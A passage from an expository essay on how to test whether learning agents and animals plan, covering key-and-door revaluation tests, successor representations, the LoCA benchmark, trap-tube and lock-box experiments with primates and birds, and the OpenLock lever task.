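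A planner with a model stores where each step leads. The demonstration changes one entry in the model, so walking into the door without the key now leads to the doorway. When the planner puts the steps together at the start, it finds that the straight route reaches the reward in four steps. It compares 0.656 with 0.349 and goes straight on its first attempt.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) support this reasoning with simulations in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. They tested such learners on a detour task, where a barrier closes a passage instead of a key opening one. They placed an agent with a successor representation next to the barrier until it had learned that the way was blocked. When returned to the start, the agent still headed for the barrier, whereas a planner took the detour.

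### Moving the reward instead

Suppose the door stays locked and the experimenter moves the reward to the cell in front of the door. The agent visits this cell and finds the reward, then visits the old reward cell and finds it empty. It doesn't walk to either cell from its usual start.

Going straight to the reward now takes 2 steps and is worth 0.81. Fetching the key first takes 8 steps and is worth 0.430. The learner with stored action values still stores 0.349 for fetching the key and 0 for going straight, so it fetches the key even though the key no longer has a use.

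An agent that uses the successor representation handles this change easily. During training, it sometimes walked to the locked door, so it already predicts a visit to the cell in front of the door, with a value of 0.81 on the straight route. It only has to change the rewards it expects at two places, and combining these with its old predictions gives the right answer.

| Learner | After the lock stops working | After the reward moves |
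|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Key 0.349, straight 0: fetches the key | Key 0.349, straight 0: fetches the key |
| Successor representation | Key 0.349, straight 0: fetches the key | Key 0.430, straight 0.810: goes straight |
| Planner with a model | Key 0.349, straight 0.656: goes straight | Key 0.430, straight 0.810: goes straight |

A correct response to a moved reward rules out only stored action values. A correct response to a changed mechanism also counts against a successor representation, so changing the mechanism is the stronger test for planning. Russek and colleagues point out that most evidence for planning in animals and people comes from experiments that change rewards, and a successor representation could explain those results. Latent learning is one example. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* uses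 these representations to explain why latent learning depends on how animals behave while they explore.

Some changes of reward are harder for a successor representation because it contains predictions about the agent's own future choices, which may be out of date. Suppose the passage forks behind the door, and the agent has always turned left to collect a reward of 1. The experimenter then puts a reward of 5 at the same distance on the right and shows it to the agent. The agent's stored predictions from the starting position include visiting the left branch but not the right, so it still values the key route at 0.349. A planner values it at 5 × 0.349 = 1.74. If a gem worth 0.5 were also one step from the starting position (0.45 after discounting), the planner would fetch the key, but the agent with the old predictions would take the gem.

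Researchers call this policy revaluation. Russek and colleagues found that an agent failed at it even when it recalculated its successor representation from a one-step model before each choice. The agent had learned every step correctly and passed the detour task, but it calculated its future visits as if it would keep choosing as it had before.

### Testing people with both kinds of change

In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) compared how people respond to the two kinds of change. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 games. Each game had two sequences of three images that led to different rewards. Participants watched the sequences until they had learned which led to the larger reward, and then rated which starting image they preferred.

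Participants next saw only the later parts of the sequences. In some games, the rewards at the two ends had swapped places. In others, each reward stayed with its final image, but the final images had swapped places, so each middle image now led to the other ending. In control games, nothing changed. Participants then rated the starting images again, without having seen them since the change.

Both changes made the other starting image better by the same amount. A planner should respond equally to both changes, while a learner with stored values should respond to neither. People who mixed these two methods would respond less than a planner but still equally to both. Only a learner using the successor representation should respond more strongly to changed rewards than to the other change.

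Participants responded to both changes, but more strongly to changed rewards than to changed sequences (p < 0.01). *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reports average scores of 0.52 for changed rewards and 0.45 for changed sequences, where a score measures how far a participant's preference moved towards the starting image that had become better. In the control games, the average change did not differ significantly from zero. Participants also took longer to answer after the sequences changed, which would make sense if they did extra planning then.

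Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people combine planning with a successor representation. As a rough estimate from the scores, if planning handled both changes equally well and the successor representation handled only the change in rewards, planning would account for 0.45 ÷ 0.52, or about 87%, of the combined response. This assumes a very simple mixture, but it shows that the experiment found a modest difference, not a general inability to deal with a changed mechanism.

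The difference could also arise if people plan in both cases but learn changed sequences more slowly than changed rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions (which place follows which). In the first experiment, participants did not learn the new rewards any sooner than the new sequences, which counts against this explanation.

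In a second experiment, participants chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and again responded more strongly to changed rewards. The experiment also included policy revaluation, which helps distinguish two explanations because it changes only the rewards. A planner that is slow to learn transitions should adapt to it easily, but an agent that uses a successor representation should have trouble.

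A system that stores individual experiences can produce the same pattern. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* tested such a model on the task, and it scored 0.52 for changed rewards and 0.34 for changed sequences. The model matched people on changed rewards but did worse than they did on changed sequences.

### The LoCA tests

One would expect model-based agents such as MuZero to pass revaluation tests easily, because programmers built planning into them. Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues checked this in *The LoCA Regret* (2020), using the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test.

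A LoCA environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. The test has three phases:

1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains everywhere until it has learned to go to T1 from most places.
2. T1 now pays only 1. The agent trains only in a small zone around T1, and a one-way passage prevents it from leaving.
3. The rewards stay the same, and the agent can start anywhere again.

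After the second phase, the agent has had every opportunity to learn that T1 pays less, but it has not made the trip from the middle of the environment to T2 since the change. A good planner should go to T2 as soon as the third phase begins. The experimenters regularly pause training and measure f, the fraction of test runs that reach T2 in time. If Δ is the number of training steps between measurements, the LoCA regret is

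Σ_i (1 − f_i) · Δ.

A planner that goes to T2 from the start has a regret of 0. An agent that never reaches T2 in the first 1,000 steps but always does afterwards has a regret of 1,000.

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried simple agents in a 25-by-4 grid. For comparison, they measured the regret of agents that learned the changed task from scratch.

| Agent | Regret from scratch (thousands) | LoCA regret (thousands) |
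|---|---|---|
| Sarsa (stored action values) | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning (stored action values) | 68.25 | 39.52 |
| Planner that recalculates all values | 7.29 | 0 |
| The same planner, with a learning rate ten times lower | 78.79 | 0 |
| Planner that updates only the current cell's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |

Ordinary training speed is a poor guide to whether an agent can plan. The slow planner was the worst of these agents when it learned from scratch, but it had a perfect LoCA score. It had enough time in the second phase to learn the new reward, and it then used planning to adjust its behavior.

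They then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, where a weak cart has to build up speed to climb a hill, and added a second end point at the bottom of the hill. MuZero's LoCA regret was 2.24 thousand with its best settings and 6.12 thousand with its worst, compared with 7.30 thousand for Sarsa, which stores values. MuZero did better than Sarsa but still needed more training to find its way to T2.

LoCA changes only a reward, but this is harder to adapt to than moving the reward in the key room. After the first phase, the agent goes to T1 from nearly everywhere, so a successor representation learned from this behaviour would predict hardly any visits to T2. The agent has to make new choices along the whole route, as in policy revaluation. Results from another set of simple agents, whose models predicted one, two or five steps ahead, fit this account. Predicting five steps ahead made learning from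 scratch faster, but it raised the LoCA regret from 1.68 to 34.77 thousand. Where the agent will be in five steps depends on the choices it makes on the way, so the prediction goes out of date when the agent should choose differently.

### Why agents built to plan failed

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test by measuring the average return from all over the environment in every phase. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible return in both the first and second phases. The test is inconclusive if the agent never masters the first phase. The third phase is now optional, but it can show whether an agent is unable to learn the changed task at all.

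They found four reasons for failure. One is that the agent updates stored values only for its current location. During the second phase, it updates only the values for places near T1, so the rest of the environment keeps its old values. They think this partly explains MuZero's results, because MuZero combines its search with stored values that it updates only for visited states.

The key room shows how search length matters. Suppose a planner searches a few steps ahead and then relies on the stored value of the cell where it stops. The demonstration raised the stored value of the cell in front of the door to 0.81. A two-step search from the start reaches that cell, so the planner correctly values the straight route at 0.9² × 0.81 = 0.656. A one-step search stops a cell earlier, where the stored value is still 0. In Mountain Car, the cart needed 80 to 120 steps to reach an end point, so a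 search would often have stopped at a state that still had its old value.

Models that depend on the agent's old behaviour, such as the models that predict several steps ahead, can also cause failure. Wan and colleagues confirmed this in a gridworld where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. Three agents with models did equally well in the first phase, but only one adapted in the second. The other two mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, so they did worse than Sarsa, which kept walking to T1 and collecting its reward of 1.

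The other two reasons came from tests of PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn their models from images. PlaNet uses its model to search for good sequences of actions, and DreamerV2 uses its model to generate imagined experience for training its policy. Both agents controlled a simulated arm in a task with two targets, and neither adapted in the second phase.

Both agents learn from a replay buffer, a large store of past experiences. When the experimenters kept the old buffer, it still contained many experiences in which T1 gave a reward of 4, so the agents' models continued to overestimate T1's reward. When they cleared the buffer and refilled it with new experiences, the models learned the correct reward for T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. This is catastrophic forgetting, where training a network on new data overwrites what it learned earlier.

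PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed even though programmers had given them a model and a way to use it. An agent that fails a revaluation test, including one with a key, may therefore still have a planning procedure that works from false information. Wan and colleagues could see this because they inspected the reward that each model predicted at every position.

Later work found ways to avoid choosing between keeping outdated data and forgetting what the agent had learned. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) discards old experiences only near the place where something changed. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) used separate models for different parts of the environment, so that updating one did not overwrite the others. With this change, PlaNet, Dreamer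 and a neural version of Dyna adapted to local changes, so their earlier failures do not show a general limit of learned models.

The test is narrow. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting* describes LoCA as a test of one ability, applying new information to places the agent has not recently visited. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds that passing a test with one local change of reward would not show that an agent can revise its knowledge selectively in general. Van Seijen and colleagues' definition of local changes includes changed mechanisms, but their experiments did not change any. A LoCA test that changed the lock would come closer to testing whether an agent understands keys.

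### Planners that learn the change too slowly

A planner in the key room can fail in the same way if the demonstration changes its model too little. Let p be the probability that the planner gives to the door opening without a key. Going straight is better only if

0.656 p > 0.349,

so p has to be above 0.53. Suppose p starts at 0 and each demonstration closes a fraction α of the gap between p and 1. With α = 0.9, one demonstration is enough. With α = 0.3, p rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66, so the planner fetches the key after one or two demonstrations and goes straight after three. With α = 0.1, it needs eight.

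An experimenter who gives only one demonstration could therefore mistake a cautious planner for an agent with stored habits. If the agent stores its values in a table, repeating the demonstration at the door would distinguish the two, because the planner eventually switches to the straight route and the other agent never does. Russek and colleagues likewise found in their simulations that some learners failed a test under every setting, while learners that could pass it still failed under bad settings.

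With neural networks, more demonstrations do not always help. Wan and colleagues trained a neural version of Dyna for longer in the second phase, and its model eventually forgot the reward at T2 completely. *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulated robots in changed environments. It compares a new method, CLAW, with agents whose models make one small correction at every step. These agents got worse with more corrections in the Walker task and never caught up with CLAW in the Go1 task.

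As with the reward estimates, the experimenter can check what the model predicts when the agent is in front of the door, to find out whether the agent failed to learn the change or failed to use it. This is straightforward if programmers built the model as a separate component, but in a network that learned to plan by itself, the experimenter would first have to find the prediction.

### Replaying old experience

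An agent can also pass the test without working anything out when it chooses. Dyna, a method from around 1990, stores action values but also updates them between real steps, using experiences from memory or ones that a learned model generates.

In the key room, three updates from memory are enough if they come in the right order and the learning rate is 1. Replaying the step into the doorway gives the cell in front of the door a value of 0.81. Replaying the step before that gives the previous cell 0.729, and replaying the first step from the start gives the straight route its correct value of 0.656. The agent then goes straight to the door on its first real attempt, as the planner does, but it only looks up a stored number.

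Replaying old memories can prevent this. If the agent also replays its failures at the locked door, the value of the straight route settles at 0.656 times the proportion of replayed attempts in which the door opened. The agent stops fetching the key only if this proportion is above 53%, the same threshold as for the planner's probability. A large store full of old failures would keep the agent fetching the key.

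Russek and colleagues found that Dyna passed tests with a moved reward, a new barrier and a changed policy when it had enough time for replay, but failed all three when it had too little. With little time for replay, an agent that combined replay with a successor representation passed only the moved-reward test. Testing an agent both immediately after the demonstration and after a pause can therefore show whether it depends on replay.

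People may also use replay. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* tested 24 participants on a two-stage task in which rewards changed at the second stage, and concluded that replaying experiences between tasks helps people plan.

Researchers disagree about whether replay is planning. Wan and colleagues use the term for Dyna's updates. Here, an agent plans only if it forms a possible course of action and evaluates its consequences. Dyna with stored memories does not meet this definition, because it evaluates single steps and never has to represent the whole route. But it does combine facts the agent learned separately, which an ordinary habit cannot do. In many trained networks, experimenters can easily rule out this kind of replay by freezing the parameters after training. The agent then cannot update stored values this way, and any replay would have to happen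 in the network's internal memory.

### Generalising without planning

The calculation for stored action values assumed that the agent keeps a separate number for each place. A neural network shares parameters between places, so an update at the door can also change the agent's behaviour at the start.

Suppose the demonstration raises the value of walking into the door by 0.81, and a fraction k of this increase carries over to the value of going straight from the starting place. The agent will go straight if 0.81k is more than 0.349, which means k must be more than about 0.43. This could happen because the network represents the two situations similarly, since in both the agent has no key and is about to approach the door. The agent would then pass the test on its first attempt, without replay or any prediction of what happens after each step.

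Sharing parameters also makes networks forget. Wan and colleagues got a linear version of Dyna to adapt by using inputs that shared few parameters, so that learning about one place affected only a few others. In a network with more sharing, the experimenter cannot assume that learning at the door won't affect what the network has learned about other places.

An experimenter could add a useful control by training the agent in some rooms with one locked door and in others with two locked doors, one behind the other, where the same key opens both. After training, the experimenter would disable only the front lock and demonstrate this at the front door. The agent would then still need the key in rooms with two doors, but not in rooms with one.

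A planner should go straight to the door in the one-door room and fetch the key first in the two-door room. A network that has only raised the value of approaching a door without a key would probably go straight to a door in both rooms. The experimenter should give the demonstration equally often in each kind of room and reset the agent after every test. Otherwise, the network might respond differently only because one room looks more like the place where it saw the demonstration.

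## Similar tests on animals and people

Psychologists who study animals have much the same problem as the experimenters in earlier sections, and they also change a device after an animal has learned to get food from it. But they can't reset an animal's memory or rerun its training with one thing changed, so they have argued at length about what each result means. Much of that argument also applies to key-and-door tests.

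### A trap that no longer works

In the trap-tube task, an animal uses a stick to push food out of a clear horizontal tube. The tube has a hole in the middle with a small container (the trap) below it, and the food lies to one side of the hole. To get the food, the animal must insert the stick at the end farther from the food, so that the stick passes over the hole and pushes the food out the other end. Pushing from the nearer end moves the food into the trap.

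Visalberghi and Limongelli gave this task to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube (*Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*). Each monkey had 140 trials. Three stayed at chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded in 95% of the last 60 trials. The experimenters then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and couldn't catch anything. Rb kept avoiding the trap, as Martin-Ordas and Call (2009) recount in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*.

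Visalberghi and Limongelli concluded that Rb relied on a rule of inserting the stick at the end farther from the food, which always works when the trap is in the middle. They also concluded that none of the four monkeys took into account how their actions affected the food.

Better evidence for this rule came from a tube with the trap off-centre. Suppose a tube is 40 cm long, with the trap 12 cm from the left end and the food 16 cm from the same end. A monkey following the rule would push from the right end, which is farther from the food, and lose the food in the trap, whereas one that understood the trap would push from the left. Rb succeeded in only 20% of trials with a tube of this kind. When the tube is turned over, by contrast, the monkey gets the food whichever end it uses.

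Adults also avoid harmless traps. Ten students used a stick to push sweets out of similar tubes, and they avoided the working traps in all 50 trials where this was possible. When the traps were turned over, making them harmless, and the sweet was nearer one end, the students still inserted the stick at the farther end in 36 of 40 trials. They did the same in 16 of 20 trials with a tube that had no trap, so most of their preference for the farther end had nothing to do with traps. Pushing from that end moves the sweet a shorter distance. When the traps were harmless and the sweet was exactly in the middle, the students used each end equally often.

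Megan, a chimpanzee that had learned the original task, chose the farther end in 39 of 40 trials with a harmless trap. Her experimenters took this as evidence that she did not understand how the trap worked. But if people who understand traps make the same choice 90% of the time, and an animal that doesn't understand them makes it 97.5% of the time, one such choice is hardly evidence, because it multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.90 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.92. Repeating the trial 40 times doesn't add much, since a subject with a habit of pushing the short way will keep doing so for the same reason.

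Some people avoid a harmless trap because they understand traps. Nineteen students looked at drawings of a table with two rakes, each of which could pull in a piece of food. One side had a hole, placed where the food shouldn't fall into it. Fifteen students chose the other side in one version of the drawing and 16 did in another, and equally many explained that this made losing the food less likely.

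In the earlier calculation about an unfamiliar door, a shorter detour needed less doubt to justify it. Avoiding a harmless trap takes no extra effort, so any doubt about whether the trap still works is enough reason to avoid it. Likewise, if a useless key lies on the agent's route, any doubt about whether it is useless is enough reason to pick it up.

Ignoring a harmless trap doesn't prove understanding either. Turning the tube over makes the trap harmless but also changes how the tube looks, and Martin-Ordas and Call note that the animal may treat it as a new problem. An animal that no longer recognises the tube would use either end at random, and so would one that knows the trap is harmless. Similarly, an agent in a key room could wander past the key because the symbol for an open door is unfamiliar, and be credited with understanding that it doesn't need the key.

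### One cue that calls for opposite actions

*Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (Seed, Hanus and Call, 2011) describes a tube that avoids both problems. It has two traps, and a rook pulls the food towards one or the other. One trap is a dead end with a black disc at the bottom, so a wrong choice always loses the food. The other is harmless, either because a disc across its top lets the food slide over it, or because it has no disc and the food falls through to where the bird can reach it.

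Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the dead end, after between 30 and 140 trials. When the experimenters swapped one type of harmless trap for the other, all seven coped immediately. But "avoid the trap with a disc at the bottom" would have been enough for that. The experimenters therefore took the dead end away and put the two harmless traps in one tube, in two versions:

- In one version, plugs closed the ends of the tube. The food could no longer come out at an end, so the bird had to pull it away from the trap with the disc on top and let it fall through the other.
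- In the other version, the tube lay directly on the shelf. Food that fell through was out of reach, so the bird had to pull it towards the disc and out at the end.

The disc looked the same in both versions but required opposite responses, so no rule of approaching or avoiding it could solve both. Six rooks performed at chance, and one solved both versions within the 20 trials it had for each. Its success is unlikely to be luck. If passing meant at least 15 correct choices out of 20, a guessing bird would pass both versions about once in 2,300 attempts, and the chance that at least one of seven guessing birds would do so is about 0.3%. One chimpanzee also passed both versions of a similar test, in which the animals moved the food with their fingers.

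A failure is less informative, because the plugs and the lowered tube were new to the birds. Martin-Ordas and Call tried to avoid this problem by changing only the hole. They took eight apes that had already solved a trap tube and gave them a tube with the same container attached below but no hole leading into it. Before the test, the apes could pull food out of the new tube with their fingers and learn that nothing fell. This is much like the demonstration in a revaluation test. Four of the eight apes relied on features that mattered to how the trap worked.

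A key room could use the design of the rook tests. An agent would first train in some rooms where the reward is behind a locked door and in others with no door or key. It would then face two test rooms, each with a key and a locked door. The reward would be behind the door in one room and on the agent's side in the other. An agent that fetches a key whenever it sees a closed door would do so in both rooms. In the second room, the experimenter could set a step limit that allows only the direct route, so an agent that fetched the key first would miss the reward. The agent wouldn't need to know about the limit, since the direct route is better anyway. This test would still not distinguish a planner from an agent following a rule that includes the reward's position, such as "fetch the key if the door is between me and the reward".

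### Same scene, different history

Apes did better on a task that required no tools. The experimenter hid food under one of two cups in the middle of a platform, then dragged one cup across an open hole and the other across a hole with a transparent cover. Any food under the first cup would have fallen, so the food had to be under the other cup. The 31 apes that Martin-Ordas and Call tested chose the right cup more often than chance, even on the first trial.

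A control tested whether the apes simply disliked cups next to holes. The experimenter dragged both cups while both holes were covered, and uncovered one hole only afterwards. The apes saw the same scene when they chose, but the open hole was no longer evidence of where the food was. Their preference disappeared. A dislike of holes would have produced the same choices in both conditions, so the apes must have used what they had seen happen.

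Experimenters could easily copy this control with agents that have internal memory. They could let an agent watch a door open and close without a key, then reset everything visible to its usual state. In the control, the agent would see the same movements, but with another figure carrying a key to the door. If the agent then skips the key only in the first case, the room's appearance at the time of the choice can't explain the difference. However, the agent would need to interpret another figure's actions, and a network that has only seen rooms without other figures may not be able to do so.

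Martin-Ordas and Call found that apes' performance on some of the trap tasks was correlated, but they doubted that the apes' knowledge was abstract enough for them to recognise broad similarities between tasks. Performance also depended heavily on details of the apparatus. In a task described by Seed and colleagues, chimpanzees had to choose between two rakes already in position, one of them behind a trap, and performed at chance in their first ten trials. When they received a single rake and could place it themselves, 80% pulled from the correct side on the first trial. The trap was the same in both cases, so we can't conclude from the failures with two rakes that these chimpanzees didn't understand it. An agent may likewise fail a key test because of the actions it has to use, for instance if it must turn to face a door before it can open it.

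### Replacing the mechanism with a picture of it

A subject could pass all these tests just by quickly learning which sights go with food. Seed and colleagues tested this possibility by comparing a real mechanism with arbitrary signs that gave the same information.

In one experiment, six chimpanzees and six bonobos chose between two strings, only one of which ran unbroken to the food. Eight of the twelve learned to choose correctly when they could see the strings. In another version, a lid covered the middle of the strings, and the experimenters stuck a broken and an unbroken string on top of the lid, directly above the real ones. These showed just as reliably which string would bring food, but none of the twelve apes learned to use them in 100 trials.

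Young children showed the same difference with a box that had traps in it. Four of eight children aged two and a half solved it when they could see the traps, as did all eight aged three and a half. When the traps were hidden under a cover and stickers marked their positions, no child of either age solved it in 40 trials, but half of the sixteen children aged six and a half did. Two of the children who failed the sticker version reliably moved the reward towards the sticker that marked the trap, so they had noticed the stickers but thought they marked the safe side.

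If success depended only on learning which visual cues predict food, the covered versions should have been about as easy as the others. Seed and colleagues conclude that the apes and children used knowledge of how objects behave, for example that a broken string won't pull anything. The covered versions may also be harder because the subject has to recognise that the sticker stands for something underneath.

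This comparison would be useful for some trained agents but not others. A language model has read about keys, so an experimenter could rename the objects, as suggested earlier, and compare how quickly it learns the two versions of the room. A small network that starts training with random parameters has no such knowledge. It already receives the key as an arbitrary code, so changing the code should make no difference. If it learns both versions equally fast, this shows only that it had no relevant knowledge beforehand, not what it learned from the task.

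### Five locks in a row

The trap tube has one part that matters, but *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* (Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern, 2013) tested ten Goffin's cockatoos on a box with five locks, each of which blocked the next. To get a piece of cashew nut behind a window, a bird had to pull out a pin, remove a screw, lift out a bolt, turn and remove a wheel, and slide a bar aside.

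One bird, Pipin, worked this out by himself in his fifth session, after less than 100 minutes with the box. Five others succeeded after watching a trained bird, practising with fewer locks first, or both. Once a bird had opened a lock, it seldom failed to open that lock again. The six successful birds then took four more tests, in which Auersperg and colleagues recorded which lock each bird touched first.

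Each test targeted a simple rule that would have been enough for the original box.

| Change to the box | Rule it targets | Group result |
|---|---|---|
| One lock missing | Always start with the pin | Right lock above chance in all four versions |
| Locks in a new order, sometimes with one missing | Open the locks in the order learned | Right lock above chance in three of five versions |
| Two locks missing | Start with any lock that moves freely | Right lock above chance in one of two versions |
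| Wheel or screw cut through, with its ends still in place | Start at the far end of the locks that touch each other | Right lock with the cut wheel, wrong lock with the cut screw |

With the screw missing, for example, the pin no longer blocks anything, so a bird that wants the nut should start with the bolt. Removing locks ruled out a rigid routine. Reordering them also ruled out a memorised sequence, at least for the three versions that the birds handled well. However, these results are averages over six birds, and an average above chance doesn't mean that every bird adapted.

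The birds got the nut in every one of these tests, so experimenters could have learned nothing from their success rate alone, as with Déletang and colleagues' agent B. The useful measure is what the subject does first, and a longer key task could use it too. If one key opens a chest that contains a second key, and the second key opens the door, an experimenter could leave the chest open from the start and record whether the agent still goes to the first key.

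A preference for the bar may explain some of these results. The birds correctly went for the bar when the wheel no longer blocked it. But they also went for the bar when the experimenters disabled the screw, even though the wheel and bolt still held the bar in place. Auersperg and colleagues suggest that this mistake came from early training, when every bird had practised with the bar alone. If so, that training may also explain the success with the disabled wheel, and perhaps the success with the wheel and screw missing, where the bar was again the right answer. A preference for the bar can't explain the results when the pin, the screw or the bolt was missing, because the right choice was then a different lock.

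With the complete, familiar box, the birds touched the pin first in only 9 of 24 trials (37.5%), which did not differ significantly from the 20% expected by chance. They chose better when a lock was missing, perhaps because the gap drew their attention and the lock beside it was often the right one. A first touch also isn't necessarily an attempt to open a lock, since these parrots explore with their beaks and feet.

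Three birds found shortcuts that suggest more than this. They lifted the bolt just far enough for the wheel to turn, or pushed the wheel out just far enough to free the bar, without removing it completely. A bird could discover this by accident if the next lock happened to move while the bird was still working on the previous one. But it then has to respond to whether the next lock is free rather than to whether the previous one is gone.

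Auersperg and colleagues think the birds combined intense exploration with learning from consequences and "some sense of goal directedness", and they warn against treating impressive solutions as proof of high-level thought. Eleven years later, Baum, Rössler and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin’s Cockatoos*, still described the mechanisms behind this behaviour as largely unknown.

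### Levers with a hidden structure

In the box, a cockatoo could see and feel how the locks fitted together. The OpenLock task hides the connections, so people and programs have to discover them by experiment.

A robotic arm can push or pull seven levers around a room. The grey levers are part of the locking mechanism and the white ones do nothing, but the participant doesn't know this at the start. Each attempt allows three actions, after which the room resets. The participant has to find every sequence that opens the door, because a single sequence is compatible with more than one underlying structure. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* describes two of these:

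- In a common-cause room with three working levers, lever A unlocks both B and C, and either of these unlocks the door. The solutions are A then B, and A then C.
- In a common-effect room, A and C each unlock B, and only B unlocks the door. The solutions are A then B, and C then B.

Suppose someone has found that A then B works. In a common-cause room they should next keep A and change the second lever, but in a common-effect room they should keep B and change the first. If earlier rooms have made them 80% sure of a common cause, they should try A then C first, and will need an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 attempts to find the other solution. Without knowing anything about the structure, they would need an average of 1.5. Knowledge of the structure can carry over to a room where all the levers have moved.

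The original study, *Human Casual Transfer* (2018), had one group of people solve five rooms with four working levers. Other groups practised on six three-lever rooms, then tried a four-lever room with either the same type of structure or the other type. People found common-cause rooms easier. Practising on the same structure helped more than practising on the other, but only when the four-lever room had a common-cause structure.

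Common-effect rooms are harder, even though guessing works equally well in both kinds of room. Someone who knows which four levers work and picks two of them at random has a 1/4 chance of opening either door: 1/4 × 1 in a common-cause room and 3/4 × 1/3 in a common-effect room. *Theory-based Causal Transfer* suggests that the difficulty depends on when a mistake becomes apparent. In a common-cause room, a wrong first lever doesn't move, so the person knows at once that the attempt has failed. In a common-effect room, three of the four levers are good first choices, so the mistake usually comes at the second step.

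### What the learning programs did

*Theory-based Causal Transfer* tested six reinforcement-learning methods from 2015 to 2017. None learned anything useful under the same conditions as people, who visited each room once and had 30 attempts there. The researchers then allowed 700 attempts per visit and went through the rooms 200 times. Across the six practice rooms, this came to as many as 840,000 attempts, compared with at most 180 for a person.

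With this much training, three of the methods learned to solve the rooms. The best of them needed about 10 attempts in common-cause rooms with four levers and about 25 in common-effect ones. A perfect participant needs at most four, one to work out the levers' roles and three for the solutions. Practice on three levers made the programs worse at four, except for one method, A2C, in common-cause rooms.

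The extra training may have encouraged the programs to memorise which levers work in each room. A program that sees the same six rooms 200 times can do well this way, but what it memorises doesn't help in a new room. The programs also observed only the current state of the levers and the door, with no record of the solutions they had already found. Without some internal memory, a program could find a second solution only by choosing partly at random. The people, unlike the programs, had used locks and levers before. These methods didn't learn the structure from six rooms, but the results don't show what a network could learn from thousands of different rooms.

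The researchers also built a learner of their own, which worked under the same conditions as people. It keeps track of which colours, positions and actions have made something move, and separately of which structures fit the solutions found so far. It chooses its next action by multiplying these two kinds of evidence,

p(step | what has happened) ∝ p(something moves | lever and action) × p(step | structures still possible),

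and considering only steps that could lead to an open door. If a sequence has no effect, the learner discards every structure that includes it.

With 40 runs per condition, this learner solved rooms it had never seen and carried its knowledge over to rooms with four levers. Like people, it found common-effect rooms harder. Practice with the same structure gave it a significant advantage in common-effect rooms (p = 0.004) and none in common-cause rooms, whereas the 2018 study reports that people had the advantage in common-cause rooms. The paper describes its results as close to the human ones, but this difference means the learner isn't a good explanation of how people transfer what they learn, even if its overall performance is similar.

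Programmers built in its planner, so its success is not evidence of learned planning either. They also gave it the possible types of structure and the assumption that the same actions always have the same effects, so it only had to find out which structure applied. The result is still useful for comparison because it shows how few attempts an agent needs when it has a suitable causal model and uses it.

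### Attempts are not a measure of understanding

The number of attempts in OpenLock measures how efficiently a participant succeeds, but not what the participant knows. A program trained only in common-cause rooms might learn the rule "after a success, keep the first lever and change the second" without representing any causal structure. In new common-cause rooms, it would need no more attempts than a program that uses a causal model.

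The order of attempts can distinguish a participant who reasons about causal structure from a program that follows the rule. Suppose a common-effect room has four working levers, and A, C and D each unlock B. A participant who has found A then B, and expects a common cause, will try A then C. The attempt fails, and this one failure rules out a common cause, because in that structure A would have unlocked C and C would have opened the door. A participant who reasons this way should move on to C then B, and then to D then B. A program with the rule would try A then D before either of these.

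Trying A then D would not prove that a program lacks a causal model, though. A program trained only in common-cause rooms has no evidence that common-effect rooms exist, and may treat lever C as broken. The researchers' learner avoids this mistake because it starts with both structures. An experimenter could likewise train a network on both kinds of room, but always with three working levers. With three levers, one failure leaves only one other sequence to try, so the choice of whether to skip A then D never arises in training. A network that skips it on the first attempt with four levers has at least generalized beyond the cases it was rewarded for.

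## What behaviour can prove about an agent's causal model

An agent could pass each key test described so far by following a rule that involves no planning, though later tests may need longer rules. The same is true of any finite set of tests. An agent chooses each action from what it has observed so far, and a finite set of tests contains only finitely many histories of observations. A program could therefore pass every test by looking up the current history in a table that lists the right action for each one. This would work even for the test with the swapped keys, because the history includes the demonstration at the door. The table would pair "the blue key opened the door, and the agent is back at the start" with the first step towards the blue key.

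Such a table can be small. Suppose the near side of the wall has 20 free cells, the key can start in any of them and the agent in any other, and the door is either open or closed. That makes 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 starting arrangements. If no attempt needs more than 30 steps, 22,800 entries are enough, and many small networks have more adjustable parameters than that. A maze with 100 free cells, 10 keys and 10 chests has about 10²⁶ arrangements, which no network could store one by one. But an experimenter might test a thousand of them, and a table covering those thousand would be enough.

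Training, however, can only fill in a table's correct responses for situations that occurred in training. If each test is new and offers two choices, a table with arbitrary entries for new situations gets 20 in a row right about once in a million attempts. An agent that passes many new tests is therefore very unlikely to be using only a table. Its success is much weaker evidence against a general rule, because a rule that fits the training rooms may fit the new ones too.

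Some researchers have instead asked what information an agent must contain to do well across a very wide range of conditions, however it works internally. An old answer is the "good regulator theorem" of 1970. It establishes far less than the claim people often cite it to support, that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. An agent that takes the same action in every state could satisfy the theorem. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved stronger results.

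### Doing well under every change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which is a causal diagram together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on some of the variables.

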